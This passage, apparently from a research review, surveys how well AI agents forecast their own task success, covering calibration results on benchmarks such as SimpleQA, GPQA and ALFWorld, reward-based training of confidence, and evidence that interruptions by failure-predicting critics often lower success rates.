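| SimpleQA | 0.121 / 0.196 / 0.655 | 0.071 / 0.178 / 0.698 | 0.075 / 0.150 / 0.727 | 0.068 / 0.140 / 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 / 0.523 / 0.593 | 0.139 / 0.258 / 0.610 | 0.124 / 0.219 / 0.704 | 0.102 / 0.213 / 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 / 0.531 / 0.614 | 0.436 / 0.278 / 0.628 | 0.072 / 0.098 / 0.617 | 0.031 / 0.090 / 0.644 |

The HLE result is probably the least informative, although it looks the most impressive. The other forecasts' scores imply that the agent answered about 10% of the HLE questions correctly, so a constant forecast of 10% would also have a Brier score of 0.09. On SimpleQA and GPQA, the AUROC rose by about 0.1, so the predictor did get better at separating successes from failures on those benchmarks.

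Zhang and colleagues also applied predictors to new tasks without refitting them. The table compares these transferred predictors with ones fitted on the new task. Both kinds use selected features.

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE: transferred / fitted there | AUROC: transferred / fitted there |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 / 0.082 | 0.732 / 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064 / 0.055 | 0.681 / 0.665 |
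| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 / 0.102 | 0.629 / 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 / 0.048 | 0.792 / 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 / 0.031 | 0.645 / 0.644 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 / 0.055 | 0.689 / 0.665 |

From MMLU-Pro to HLE, the ranking transferred fully, but the probabilities were off by an average of 50 percentage points. A small sample of outcomes from the new task might be enough to correct the probabilities. A general predictor fitted on seven benchmarks and applied to GAIA had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than one fitted on GAIA itself, 0.118 compared with 0.142. It did worse on the other two measures, and its Brier score of 0.245 is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

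The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. It also uses the last step of the record, so it produces a forecast only after the work is done.

### Training the agent on the final outcome

Hathidara trains the agent itself to give a useful forecast at every step. In each of 120 rounds, a Qwen2.5-7B agent made six attempts at each of four ALFWorld tasks. When an attempt ended, its outcome Y became the label for all of its steps, and each step's forecast c earned a reward based on the Brier score:

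reward = 1 − (c − Y)².

When an attempt fails, a forecast of an 80% chance of success receives a reward of 0.36, and a forecast of 20% receives 0.96. The training method, GRPO, compares the six attempts at a task and reinforces steps whose reward, counting both outcome and forecast, is above the group's average. Smaller rewards encourage the right format and discourage the agent from always choosing the same extreme.

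With four variants of this reward, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Most of that improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. The mean forecast fell from 48% to 8–16%. Although 20% of attempts succeeded, only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last longer. Forecasting 5% at every step would also give a Brier score of about 0.05.

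About 20% of steps among the first three belong to successful attempts, so a constant forecast of 20% would score about 0.16 there. The trained agents scored 0.137–0.157, so their forecasts contained some information beyond the success rate, but not much.

### Foresight or difficulty

Hathidara's comparisons within tasks and at the same step number show how much of the improvement comes from foresight. The table gives the AUROC for each comparison, with the range across the four trained agents.

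| Comparison | Untrained | Trained | Step count alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts, all steps | 0.74 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.82–0.85 |
| All attempts, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.50 |
| Different tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 | – |
| Same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 | – |
| Same task and same step number, all steps | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.50 |

Across all steps, the step count predicts the outcome better than the trained agents' confidence does. It has no such lead in the first three steps, where the trained agents still improved on the untrained one. But training did not significantly improve the agents' ability to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. These within-task comparisons rest on only 7–13 tasks, so they could have missed a modest gain.

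The remaining benefit was that the agent recognized hard tasks earlier. At the first step, before the environment had returned any feedback, the training raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.64–0.70. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, the share that led to success rose from 49% to 56–66%. But the training would be almost no help to a user choosing which tasks to give the agent. When the agent attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, its success rate was 35–36% with or without the training.

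In TextWorld, forecasts in the first three steps became slightly better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. A control agent that had learned only to write the number in the right format did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.52 compared with 0.51, so the outcome reward may not have caused the gain.

Other failure predictors need the same check. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 on telecom customer-service tasks and examines how much of such a score remains when the model and the task are held fixed. For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends reporting the AUROC among attempts at the same issue alongside the overall AUROC, because the cause of a failure determines whether a retry can help.

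### Why early confidence fails in long searches

Li and colleagues tested research agents whose confidence predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.60 halfway through a search, compared with 0.85 at the end. The agents were also overconfident. Halfway through, their mean confidence was 77%, but their success rate was 31%. The ECE was 0.46 at that point and still 0.34 at the end.

This is compatible with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who made their predictions from finished records, but it suggests that their approach would not work well for early warnings. When Li and colleagues combined stated confidence with four measures based on token probabilities, the combination predicted no better than stated confidence alone at any point in the search.

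The conflict with Hathidara's results is more genuine, since his trained agents reached 0.74–0.79 within three steps. Training explains only part of the gap, because his untrained agent already scored 0.69. The choice of measure doesn't explain much either, because both figures come from comparing attempts at different tasks. Another possible explanation is that Li and colleagues left out attempts with fewer than 11 steps, which may be the easiest to predict.

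How well an agent's confidence tracks the outcome probably depends most on the task. GLM-4.7, stating its confidence at every step, had an AUROC of 0.56–0.62 during searches and 0.66–0.72 during command-line work on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Two Qwen models scored 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through the command-line tasks. Li and colleagues point out that a search agent can simply drop a bad lead, while a command-line agent has to keep working with the files it has changed. Early trouble would then be a better predictor of the outcome in command-line work. The agents also changed direction less often on Terminal-Bench, which fits this explanation, but a wider spread of difficulty among the command-line tasks could also account for the higher AUROC.

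Neither study trained an agent's forecasts on long searches, so training might still raise the 0.60.

### When a correct warning does harm

A good forecast is useful only if someone can act on it. Lin and colleagues express this as the advantage of an intervention i, where U is the value of the result:

A_i(h_t) = E[U | intervene, h_t] − E[U | continue, h_t].

Two attempts with the same chance of failure can have very different values of A_i, because a mistake in one may be easier to repair than a mistake in the other.

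Suppose that 70 of 100 runs would succeed if left alone. A monitor flags 24 of the 30 that would fail and 14 of the 70 that would succeed. Interrupting the flagged runs rescues 20% of the 24 that would fail, or 4.8 runs, and ruins 40% of the 14 that would succeed, or 5.6 runs. The monitor catches 80% of the failures, but using it causes a net loss of 0.8 successful runs. At these rates, more than two thirds of the flags would have to be correct for interruptions to increase the number of successes, and here 63% are. A monitor that flagged all 30 failures and no successes would rescue only six runs.

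Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in the success rate as

change = p · r − (1 − p) · d,

where p is the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failures that become successes, and d the share of successes that become failures. Interventions help when p is above d/(r + d). In the example, r is 4.8/30 = 16% and d is 5.6/70 = 8%, so the failure rate would have to exceed 33%, and it is 30%.

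Researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter critic to predict failure from an agent's steps. Its AUROC was 0.94, but this was measured on only 21 new tasks, with tasks of different difficulty pooled together. When the critic's predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its instructions. The table gives success rates in percent. The ranges cover both interventions, each with and without recalibrated forecasts.

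| Agent | HotpotQA: alone / with critic | GAIA: alone / with critic | ALFWorld: alone / with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 / 49.7–54.7 | 18.9 / 8.9–14.5 | 5.8 / 6.9–8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 / 66.7–70.3 | 34.4 / 23.3–31.1 | 14.7 / 13.4–15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 / 34.7–38.5 | 46.7 / 12.2–16.7 | 16.1 / 15.3–16.6 |

No version raised the success rate on HotpotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 points on each. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, the clearest gain was 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B.

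The interruptions themselves seem to have caused most of the harm. Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotpotQA was 49% with random interruptions as frequent as the critic's, and 51% with the critic at its usual threshold. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of attempts that were about to succeed. An agent that had the right answer would drop it, start an unnecessary search, and trigger further interruptions.

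Even if the system had interrupted only attempts that were going to fail, success on HotpotQA would have risen by just 4–8 points, while always choosing the better of two finished attempts would have added 7–11 points. Li and colleagues likewise found that, for a similar number of steps, restarting a search that ended with low confidence worked better than stopping midway to reflect. Early warnings may still reduce computation. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, a system that abandoned and restarted unpromising runs cut token use by 15–20% while wrongly flagging 5% of good runs.

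Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on about 50 tasks, with and without interventions, to estimate p, r and d before using a critic. Their formula will always match the results it was calculated from, so a trial's predictions have to be tested on other tasks. In their ALFWorld trial, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which means interventions should help when the failure rate is above 82%. The failure rate was 89%, and the interventions helped Qwen-3-8B on the full set of 202 tasks. But with a success rate of 11%, each pass through 50 tasks gives only about five successes for estimating d. An operator whose agent rarely succeeds would need a larger trial, and the researchers warn that estimates from one kind of task probably won't hold for another.
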